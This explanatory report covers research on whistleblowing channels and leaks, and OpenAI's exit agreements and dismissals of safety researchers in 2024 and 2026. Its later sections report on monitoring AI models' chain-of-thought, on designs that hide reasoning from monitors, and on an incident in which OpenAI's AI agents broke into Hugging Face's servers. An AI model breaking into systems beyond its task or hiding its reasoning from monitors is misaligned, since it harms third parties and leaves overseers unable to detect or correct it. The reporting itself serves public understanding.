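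Companies with more internal reports had fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and the sums involved were smaller. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an earlier version of the study, covering more than 900 companies. Companies whose hotline use was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically vary, had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

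These associations do not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. However, the severity of a company's problems cannot explain why complaints and lawsuits moved in opposite directions, because serious problems should increase both. The authors conclude that managers probably use the reports to deal with problems early.

Good management is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the study's data, the companies that used their hotlines most were more profitable, while those with weak corporate governance or signs of manipulated earnings used them less. A well-run company may both encourage complaints and break the law less often, even if the complaints change nothing. Researchers can adjust for a company's profits or age, but not for the honesty of its senior managers, which they cannot observe.

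An experiment could separate these explanations. A company with 200 offices could open a new channel in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups a year later. Random selection would spread the honest managers roughly evenly between the groups. The experiment could measure the effect on internal complaints quite precisely, but it could not measure the effect on bulk leaks, because there would probably be none in either group. A laboratory experiment gets around the rarity of leaks by giving volunteers an invented dilemma, but it cannot reproduce the risk of prison or the loss of a career.

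Researchers also need to know what happens after someone complains, because a company's policy documents may not show whether anyone answers its hotline. Soltes (2020) noted in *Paper Versus Practice*, a field study of company hotlines, that little was known, beyond isolated examples, about how they responded to actual claims of misconduct.

Lawsuits are a poor proxy for leaks. The 2018 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog includes a more direct test, which found no association between heavy use of internal hotlines and more employee reports to regulators. This should reassure managers who fear that inviting complaints will send more employees to regulators, but it does not support the hope that internal complaints replace external ones.

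Some writers are more confident. Welch (2020), in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, argued that where an internal system is missing or underused, problems go unaddressed, so employees report them externally. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research, lists fewer reports to the authorities among the benefits of internal reporting, partly because companies that learn of fraud can stop it. Both arguments are plausible, and the 2018 result does not refute them, because troubled companies might have more internal and external reports, which would hide a real reduction in external ones. But the claim that hotlines keep complaints inside goes beyond what the 2018 study measured.

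### Second-hand and incomplete reports

The hotline records are also relevant to the dispute over the 2019 Ukraine complaint, whose author had not heard the President's call. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, report that second-hand complaints were, on average, more useful than first-hand ones for preventing lawsuits and fines. Employees often used first-hand reports for minor personal matters, such as a broken thermostat, while second-hand reports were more likely to concern serious misconduct by a colleague, such as embezzlement.

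The authors point out that until August 2019, the intelligence community's complaint form told employees that the inspector general needed "reliable, first-hand information" to find an urgent concern credible. Their results suggest that such a rule would discard some of the most valuable complaints. They recommend using hearsay alone to begin an inquiry, but not as a sufficient basis for action. But it is easier to check whether a colleague has stolen money than whether a senior official restricted a report for political reasons, so second-hand complaints may be less useful in intelligence work.

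Complaints with few details were also surprisingly useful. Compliance officers told the researchers that some employees submit a vague report to see who will respond, then explain the rest only in conversation. The complainant in the Gabbard case began with a single page that left out the most restricted information. An inspector general who rejects thin complaints without a conversation will lose employees who start this way, and some of them may then take their concerns to someone else.

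About 71.5 per cent of hotline users gave their names. The study's data, including this figure, come from companies that had bought a hotline from one vendor. That vendor has a commercial interest in the conclusion that more reports are a good sign.

### Why federal employees stay silent

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares surveys of federal employees from 1992 and 2010, which drew about 13,000 and 42,000 responses. Both surveys asked employees whether they had personally seen, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past year. The share who said yes fell from 17.7 to 11.1 per cent. The table shows what some of them did about it. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

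| Response to the activity | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report it | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| Told their immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Told a higher-level supervisor | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Told the agency's inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Told a member of Congress or congressional staff | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Told the news media | 0.2% | 0.6% |

For every respondent who went to the news media in 2010, nearly 60 did not report the activity at all. This fits the suspicion that people who distrust a channel usually stay silent rather than leak. The share who went to the media tripled between the surveys, but that was roughly five respondents in 1992 and fewer than 30 in 2010, too few to establish a trend. Some respondents may also have hidden their contact with a journalist, even in a voluntary survey.

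In 2010 the board also asked all respondents what would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing the next day. The most common concern, at 74 per cent, was whether they had enough proof. Believing that nothing would be done would influence 54 per cent to some or a great extent, they said, compared with 37 per cent for fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. A third would worry about not knowing whom to tell.

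These answers suggest that a channel that protects people but ignores their complaints would not address one of the main reasons for silence. MacLean's experience supports this. The officials he told before he called a reporter did not punish him for telling them, but they would not act. The weakness of the evidence is that respondents were imagining a situation. People may find it easier to say they doubt their proof than to admit, even to themselves, that they would be afraid.

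The board found that employees trusted official investigators more than the media. Only 23 per cent believed the media would keep their identity secret if they asked. Some leakers, including Manning and Snowden, nevertheless trusted outside recipients with large numbers of secret documents. The survey describes typical civil servants, so its findings may not apply to the very unusual people who leak in bulk. It also covered only 24 departments and agencies, which did not include the CIA.

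### Reprisal and the fear of it

Among employees who had reported wrongdoing and been identified, 36.9 per cent said in 1992 that they had experienced or been threatened with reprisal. The figure was 36.2 per cent in 2010, after Congress had strengthened the law protecting them in 1994 and 2002.

Reporters' anonymity improved more than managers' behaviour did. The share of reporters whose identity became known fell from 53 to 43 per cent. Assuming that only identified reporters suffered reprisals, the share of all reporters who felt punished or threatened fell from about 20 to 15 per cent, almost entirely because more of them stayed anonymous. However, one inspector general's office told the board that wrongdoers can often work out from circumstantial evidence who reported them.

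These figures measure perceptions of reprisal. An employee may attribute a bad appraisal to a complaint when the manager had another reason, and may count as reprisal things the law does not forbid, such as being shunned by co-workers. Shunning by co-workers or managers was the most common form in 2010, experienced by 63.5 per cent of those who perceived reprisal. Only about 400 people answered the detailed questions about reprisal, so the margin of error is about five percentage points.

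The board also asked inspectors general what they would advise someone they cared about who was thinking of making a disclosure. Many would encourage it, but most of those added a warning about the consequences, especially retaliation. The inspectors general had reason to present their own channel favourably, which makes their warnings somewhat more credible.

Later surveys also asked about retaliation that respondents had seen happen to others. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 8.1 per cent of respondents had seen or experienced retaliation for whistleblowing in 2010, 14.3 per cent in 2016 and 6.5 per cent in 2021. Perceived retaliation therefore rose after Congress strengthened the general Act again in 2012, then fell without a comparable change in the law. Stronger rights might have encouraged more people to report,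 and so exposed more of them to retaliation. The fall is also hard to interpret, because many employees were working from home during the pandemic and saw less of what happened to their colleagues, and because the response rate dropped from 58 per cent in 2010 to 33 per cent in 2021.

In the most recent survey, only 22.5 per cent of federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution. That is much lower than the 42 per cent who told the Merit Systems Protection Board in 2010 that they could disclose wrongdoing without worrying that it would make their lives harder. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation that studies the federal workforce, conducted the recent survey of 11,083 employees in November and December 2025, after the government had cancelled its own annual survey.

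Both the questions and the samples differ. The Partnership had no official staff list to sample from, and it warns against direct comparison with the government's earlier surveys. Employees angry with the administration may have been more willing to take part. According to the Partnership's Data Dashboard, contractors and active-duty military staff were not eligible, so nobody in Snowden's or Manning's position could have answered.

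Even reliable evidence that confidence in internal channels fell would not show how the fall affected leaks. If leaks rose in 2026, employees might have leaked because they no longer trusted the channels or because they objected to more of what the government was doing, and both could easily happen in the same year.

### Fraud reporters who tried inside first

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement. Award winners have all legally reported outside their companies, so researchers can look at what they did before going to the SEC to test whether people usually try an internal channel first.

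The SEC's annual reports from the late 2010s state that around four-fifths of the award recipients who were current or former employees had first raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. Most of these employees therefore went to the SEC after their company had been given a chance to act.

The share of SEC whistleblowers who first reported internally does not measure how well internal channels work, because it leaves out employees who reported internally and went no further. Suppose 1,000 employees of one company report fraud internally. Forty are dissatisfied and go on to the SEC, and ten others go there directly. Of the 50 people who reach the SEC, 80 per cent reported internally first, but 96 per cent of the internal complaints never left the company. At a second company, only 50 employees report internally, 40 of them go on to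 the SEC, and ten others go there directly. The share is still 80 per cent, even though four out of five employees who used this company's internal channel went on to the SEC.

The award rules also encourage internal reporting. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), employees do not have to report internally, but doing so can increase their award, which is between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. Awards are available only where the penalties exceed $1 million. That year the Commission awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two individuals. Award winners are therefore a very small and unusually successful group, which excludes people who reported internally and then went to the SEC with weak evidence.

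The SEC's programme suggests how a second channel can help an employee whose managers refuse to act. The SEC is outside the company and can investigate and penalise it, so the employee has somewhere lawful to go before the press. Drake and Snowden could not turn to an outside authority that had comparable power over the NSA and no stake in the programmes they opposed.

### Support at work and insider misconduct

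Organisations that hold secrets usually try to prevent theft by restricting access, monitoring staff and punishing offenders. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argues for also giving employees reasons to stay loyal. One is perceived organisational support, the belief that an employer values its staff and cares about their welfare. A related abstract, *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, adds engagement with the job and connections with co-workers. It warns that relying too heavily on coercion can make insider threats worse.

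*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* argues that support softens employees' reactions to stress, so that fewer of them turn against the organisation, while ever tighter controls eventually destroy goodwill. A complaints channel could contribute to that support if employees saw it resolve disputes fairly, or undermine it if they saw colleagues suffer for using the channel.

Parts of the earlier cases fit this account. Manning was isolated in her unit, and Snowden began his mass downloads 20 days after a rebuke. But many thousands of lonely soldiers never leak anything, and contractors are often rebuked without leaking. Anyone who looks back through a known leaker's history will nearly always find a grievance.

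The research behind the Carnegie Mellon proposals has the same limitation. It drew on three insider incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations. Three incidents can help researchers decide what to study, but without a comparison group of similar employees who stayed loyal, researchers cannot tell how far support reduces the risk. Insider misconduct also includes fraud and sabotage, which have little to do with conscience.

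In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, 64.7 per cent of employees who felt safe disclosing wrongdoing counted as "engaged" with their work, against 18.5 per cent of those who did not. A safe channel might make employees more committed, but contented employees may also answer every question about their employer favourably. The survey did not measure whether disengaged employees later took any material.

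### How many leaks would a study need?

Katherine Herbig tried to include every publicly known American spy in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a report for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. The report covers 209 people, or about three a year, and divides their offences into five types: classic espionage, leaks, acting as a foreign government's agent, breaking export controls, and economic espionage. Conscience-motivated leakers can account for only some of the leak cases, and those who took files in bulk are fewer still.

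The types are based on what people did, not why. Laatsch would be a classic spy because he offered secrets to a foreign government, even though he gave a political reason. A leaker who wanted to impress a journalist would be in the same group as one who wanted to stop a crime. Researchers who want to count ideological cases have to judge motives themselves, often from what the offender said after arrest.

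Bulk leaks are so rare that it is very hard to tell whether a new channel has worked. Suppose that an average of five would occur in a decade if nothing changed, and only two occur in the ten years after the government introduces a better channel. That is less than half the expected number, but the difference could be due to chance.

If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of each possible number of leaks. With five expected in a decade, the probability of exactly *k* leaks is e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k!. Adding the results for zero, one and two gives e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 12.5), or about 0.12. Two or fewer leaks would occur in about 12 per cent of decades even if the channel had no effect.

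The next table compares that situation with one in which the channel really does halve the rate.

| True effect of the channel | Expected leaks in a decade | Chance of two or fewer | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12% | 4% |
| Halves the rate | 2.5 | 54% | 29% |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. With five leaks expected in a decade, only a decade with one leak or none would qualify. A channel that halved the rate would produce such a decade just 29 per cent of the time, so a ten-year study would usually miss even this large benefit. To have a nearly 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need a period in which they expected 20 leaks, which would take 40 years at five a decade.

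This calculation is still optimistic, because it assumes that everyone knows the true rate was five leaks a decade. In practice they would know only that there were five leaks in one decade and two in the next. If the rate had not changed, each of the seven leaks would have been equally likely to fall in either decade, and two or fewer would fall in the second about 23 per cent of the time.

Leaks may not be independent either. Snowden knew about Drake's prosecution and had defended Manning to a colleague, and one well-publicised leak could inspire or deter the next. If leaks cluster, long quiet periods will be more common than the formula predicts, and a quiet decade will be even weaker evidence.

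Other conditions also change over ten years. After Snowden's leaks the NSA tightened its controls on copying files, and in 2018 Congress extended protection to contractor employees. If leaks by contractors fell after both changes, researchers could not tell from the numbers alone which one was responsible. Leaks might also have fallen because an agency pursued fewer programmes that its staff objected to.

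Counting leaks also gives each one equal weight, though Winner sent one report and Manning sent hundreds of thousands of files. If a channel stopped four leakers like Winner but missed one like Manning, the count would fall sharply while most of the danger remained. Measuring damage instead would not help much, because a single case could outweigh all the others in a decade.

Researchers can measure things that are more common than leaks, such as how many employees know where to report, how long complaints take and whether complainants receive a reasoned answer. Changes in these figures could show within a year or two that a channel had become more credible. Researchers would still have to infer whether leaks became rarer as a result.

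### From fraud reports to ideological leaks

The findings on fraud and waste apply best to leakers who wanted a particular abuse corrected. The complaint about Trailblazer resembled a corporate fraud report because it concerned wasted money and investigators could test it against documents. Manning's concern about the 15 detainees also had a specific remedy. In cases like these, as the surveys suggest, people are probably more willing to report if they think someone will act, and investigators can probably learn a lot from an incomplete or second-hand account.

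The hotline results depend on managers wanting to know about misconduct. Embezzlement harms the company, so its leaders gain by catching it before a lawsuit begins. They gain nothing comparable from a complaint about a practice they approved. The NSA's leaders already knew about the bulk collection of telephone records, so telling them about it would not have led to the kind of correction that may explain the fall in lawsuits.

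Fraud also has an agreed definition and a regulator that can punish it. Someone who objects to a lawful war or a court-approved surveillance programme may agree with the organisation about every fact and still reject its decision. More proof will not settle that disagreement, although lack of proof was the most common worry among federal employees.

A company benefits if its hotline resolves 90 complaints out of 100, because each one might have become a lawsuit. But an organisation that fears losing its most valuable secrets may have 100 employees with a serious moral objection and only one who would copy an archive. If that person is among the ten whom the channel fails to satisfy, resolving the other 90 objections will not prevent the leak. People willing to risk prison for a cause are probably harder to satisfy than the average complainant, so a channel's success rate with ordinary complaints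 is likely to overstate how well it protects against bulk leaks.

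## OpenAI's exit agreements and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers in April 2024 and three more at the start of October 2026. Both times it accused them of mishandling confidential information. Four of the five say it was punishing them for raising safety or security concerns. OpenAI's staff have no inspector general, so an internal complaint goes to managers, executives or board members, who may have approved the decision it is about.

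An employee who objects to what an AI company is doing can criticise it, share its confidential information with an outsider, or copy its model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism, which need not reveal any secret. Its stated reasons for the dismissals concerned confidential information, and it has not publicly accused any of the five of taking weights.

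### Aschenbrenner's security memo

The Decoder, citing The Information, reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner had worked on Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, but Aschenbrenner apparently did not.

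In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its weights or research secrets. According to the summary of his account in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI did not respond to the memo, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says the company reprimanded him for doing so, searched for a reason to fire him, and told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he had not written it.

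The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. He called the document harmless and said it was normal at OpenAI to ask outsiders for comments this way. The company told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

No independent body has published a finding on which account is right. Later reporting supports the security concerns in his memo more than his explanation of the dismissal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who described years of staff warnings to executives and the board. They said anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection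 against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he lost his job partly for using an internal channel, since he took his warning to the board, which supervises OpenAI's managers. An employee can be right to warn the board and still break a confidentiality rule by sending a different document to outside researchers.

### Equity in exchange for silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Transformer reports that he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company. He later said the equity had made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

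In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper explained in Vox why he had faced that choice. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They also could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the share sales it organised, which were almost the only way to turn the equity into money because the company was private.

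Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI similar powers, although a signature does not prove that he had read those passages. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where those clauses were mutual.

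These agreements were poorly designed for protecting secrets. Ordinary confidentiality terms already covered technical information, so the additional clause mostly stopped people from expressing opinions. It may have made anonymous leaks more attractive, because former employees who criticised OpenAI openly risked losing a large amount of money, and they might avoid that loss by speaking to a journalist in secret.

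### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former AI company staff published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes them, and asked the companies for four commitments:

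- **Criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or withhold vested benefits from critics.
- **An anonymous process.** Current and former staff could take concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- **Open discussion.** Staff could raise concerns with those recipients and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
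- **Confidential information as a last resort.** A company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last commitment went much further than the others because it would have protected some leaks. It resembles the requirement in Australian law that officials normally try reporting internally before going public. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether the other processes had failed, and an employee and a company are likely to disagree about that.

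Platformer criticised the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. That made the accusation hard to assess, but the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from explaining their concerns. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline run for the company does not provide the independent recipient the signatories requested, even if callers stay anonymous.

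A month later, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC. The Washington Post reported that they accused OpenAI of requiring staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower payments. The SEC was a lawful external channel and well suited to the complaint, because it polices agreements that discourage people from contacting it. It does not appear to have announced any penalty.

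Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, after employees had also warned that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its latest model. In the U.S. Senate letter, they pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan separately asked about the company's whistleblower protections to judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

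OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In it, the company promises not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns in good faith and recognises their right to report to government agencies. Publication lets outsiders hold OpenAI to those promises. But the company still investigates alleged breaches of its own policy, much as an agency head decides on a remedy for reprisal under Directive 19.

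### The dispute over monitoring AI models

The dismissals of 2026 grew out of a disagreement about how much of an AI model's reasoning people should be able to read. OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers read these steps for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Jasmine Wang, that urged companies to preserve researchers' ability to do this. Balesni and Korbak later joined OpenAI, and Wang became a programme manager on its safety team.

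A model can also do more of its reasoning internally, before it writes each word. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that this seems to make models more capable but may leave less of that reasoning for people to read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the three came into conflict with the company over such designs.

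In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a channel on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, where about two dozen colleagues could see it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

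Korbak's contact with outsiders came from a different task. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI behaviour, conduct a limited investigation and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

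Wang and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies had meanwhile signed an open letter calling for slower AI development. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the three, Wang coined the word "pacing" for this idea.

All three had also criticised the industry or OpenAI in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI tolerated a good deal of criticism before the leak inquiry, which supports its claim that it does not dismiss people for speaking out. But its tolerance may have ended when the criticism became more damaging.

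### From a leak inquiry to dismissal

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article "confused", but said he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Eight days later a U.S. Senate (2026) letter named two of the reported design changes, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", and noted that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor. The general concern was therefore public, but OpenAI still had reason to protect the details of the model's design.

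Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three named researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set messages to delete automatically after a chosen time.

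A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. Korbak later wrote that a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out of the building.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. He told the Wall Street Journal that he takes confidentiality seriously and never shares such information with reporters. METR has since hired him.

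### The two accounts

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It gave a longer answer on 9 October, in an unsigned note from its research leaders that Financial Express reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They also said that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that critical debates about safety happened at OpenAI every day. They promised to stay forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

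According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

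The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each reports a different spoken reason:

| Person | Concern | Channels used | Reason that OpenAI gave, by that person's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Designs that hide a model's reasoning | Slack, colleagues, an executive and a board member, with a version for Greenblatt | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations |
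| Korbak | Losing the ability to monitor AI agents, and METR's limited access | Objections inside OpenAI, and contact with METR as part of his job | The way he communicated with METR |
| Wang | The speed of AI development | An open letter signed by staff at several companies | She accessed an executive's email |

Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. The inbox remained mixed with her own in her phone's mail app, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and did not share the contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

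On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted in good faith under the norms of the time. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, Korbak believed that building trust with the evaluators was within its rules, and Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* lists their recommendations that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety specialists.

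OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Associated Press (2026) reported that Balesni remained convinced the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

The different reasons do not by themselves show that OpenAI invented a pretext, since three people can break rules in different ways. Its refusal to explain is more troubling. Privacy is a good reason not to publish someone's misconduct, but it does not explain why OpenAI would not describe it in writing to the person concerned, as Balesni publicly invited it to do. A company expecting a lawsuit might avoid giving written reasons even for a justified dismissal, so the refusal is only weak evidence of retaliation.

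Outsiders also cannot fully verify the researchers' account, because the disappearing-message setting deleted messages that could have shown whether Korbak and Balesni kept to permitted subjects. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and people who discuss sensitive work do have good reasons to use them. OpenAI may have other evidence, such as records from its own systems, that it has not described.

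Comparing the three dismissed employees with the others the investigators called in would help. If OpenAI disciplined everyone who had used Signal with outside researchers, the dismissals would look more like ordinary rule enforcement. If it kept employees who had done the same but had not criticised the company, the three would have a much stronger case. OpenAI has published nothing that would allow this comparison.

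### Where authorised contact ended

Greenblatt's two roles help explain how both sides could sincerely believe they were right. As a METR contractor, he was helping with an investigation that OpenAI had approved, but he was also campaigning against designs that OpenAI might have been using. Korbak's job required him to talk to Greenblatt about the records of the Hugging Face attack, but it did not obviously permit him to discuss the design of Astra. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal on opaque designs, provided he left out company secrets.

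Permission to discuss a subject with someone may also not cover every means of communication. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI cited his contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". If his messages concerned only the investigation, his offence was using Signal instead of Slack. A company can reasonably require employees to use an approved service so that it keeps a record, but breaking that rule would be much less serious than revealing a secret design.

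Rules written in advance could have settled these questions. Anthropic, a rival company, later told its staff to share information with METR, except model designs, which suggests that OpenAI's worry about such details was at least partly genuine. Korbak also wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

The law probably offered the three little protection for what they shared outside the company. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, argued that California protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes his view that such disclosures probably should not be protected either. He has a good case, because a private group may have no duty to keep a secret and an employee could call almost any outsider a safety expert. But an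 employee with a technical concern needs a recipient who understands it, and in 2026 many of the people best able to judge a model's design worked at organisations like METR and Redwood.

The independent organisation proposed in the "right to warn" letter would have been such a recipient. If OpenAI had named one and set the terms in advance, Balesni could have given it the full proposal, including technical details, without having to judge for himself what to remove. The organisation might still have been unable to stop the designs, since choosing a less transparent model was probably lawful and OpenAI's leaders were entitled to make that choice. An independent reviewer of the dismissals would have helped more directly, because the reviewer could have read the evidence confidentially and decided whether OpenAI had applied its rules fairly.

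### Congress and the new outside assessors

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they sent 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why OpenAI could dismiss them for it, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply appears to have become public. The Democrats could not force OpenAI to answer while Republicans controlled the House, though Republican control was due to end in January 2027.

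Their letter also described an earlier failure of the internal channel. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. It is easier to detect an attack after studying it, but the result suggests that the two employees had identified a real problem.

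California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies. Both inquiries concern safety and security incidents, not the treatment of the three researchers. As of December 2026, none of the three appeared to have sued OpenAI, and no court or regulator had published a finding on why it fired them.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit outside scrutiny. In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four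 seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack.

The rules on conversations matter most to a worried employee. OpenAI has approved a list of staff who may speak to Apollo's assessors, and the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. They can ask to speak to additional people, but an employee who is not on the list cannot discuss a concern with them in detail without OpenAI finding out. The urgent-concern procedure has the same weakness, since an intelligence employee must notify the agency head before contacting Congress directly.

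Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. These terms give the assessors some independence, and the approved list at least tells staff what OpenAI permits. But none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, so an employee who thinks the company is breaking them still has no outside assessor with a mandate to investigate.

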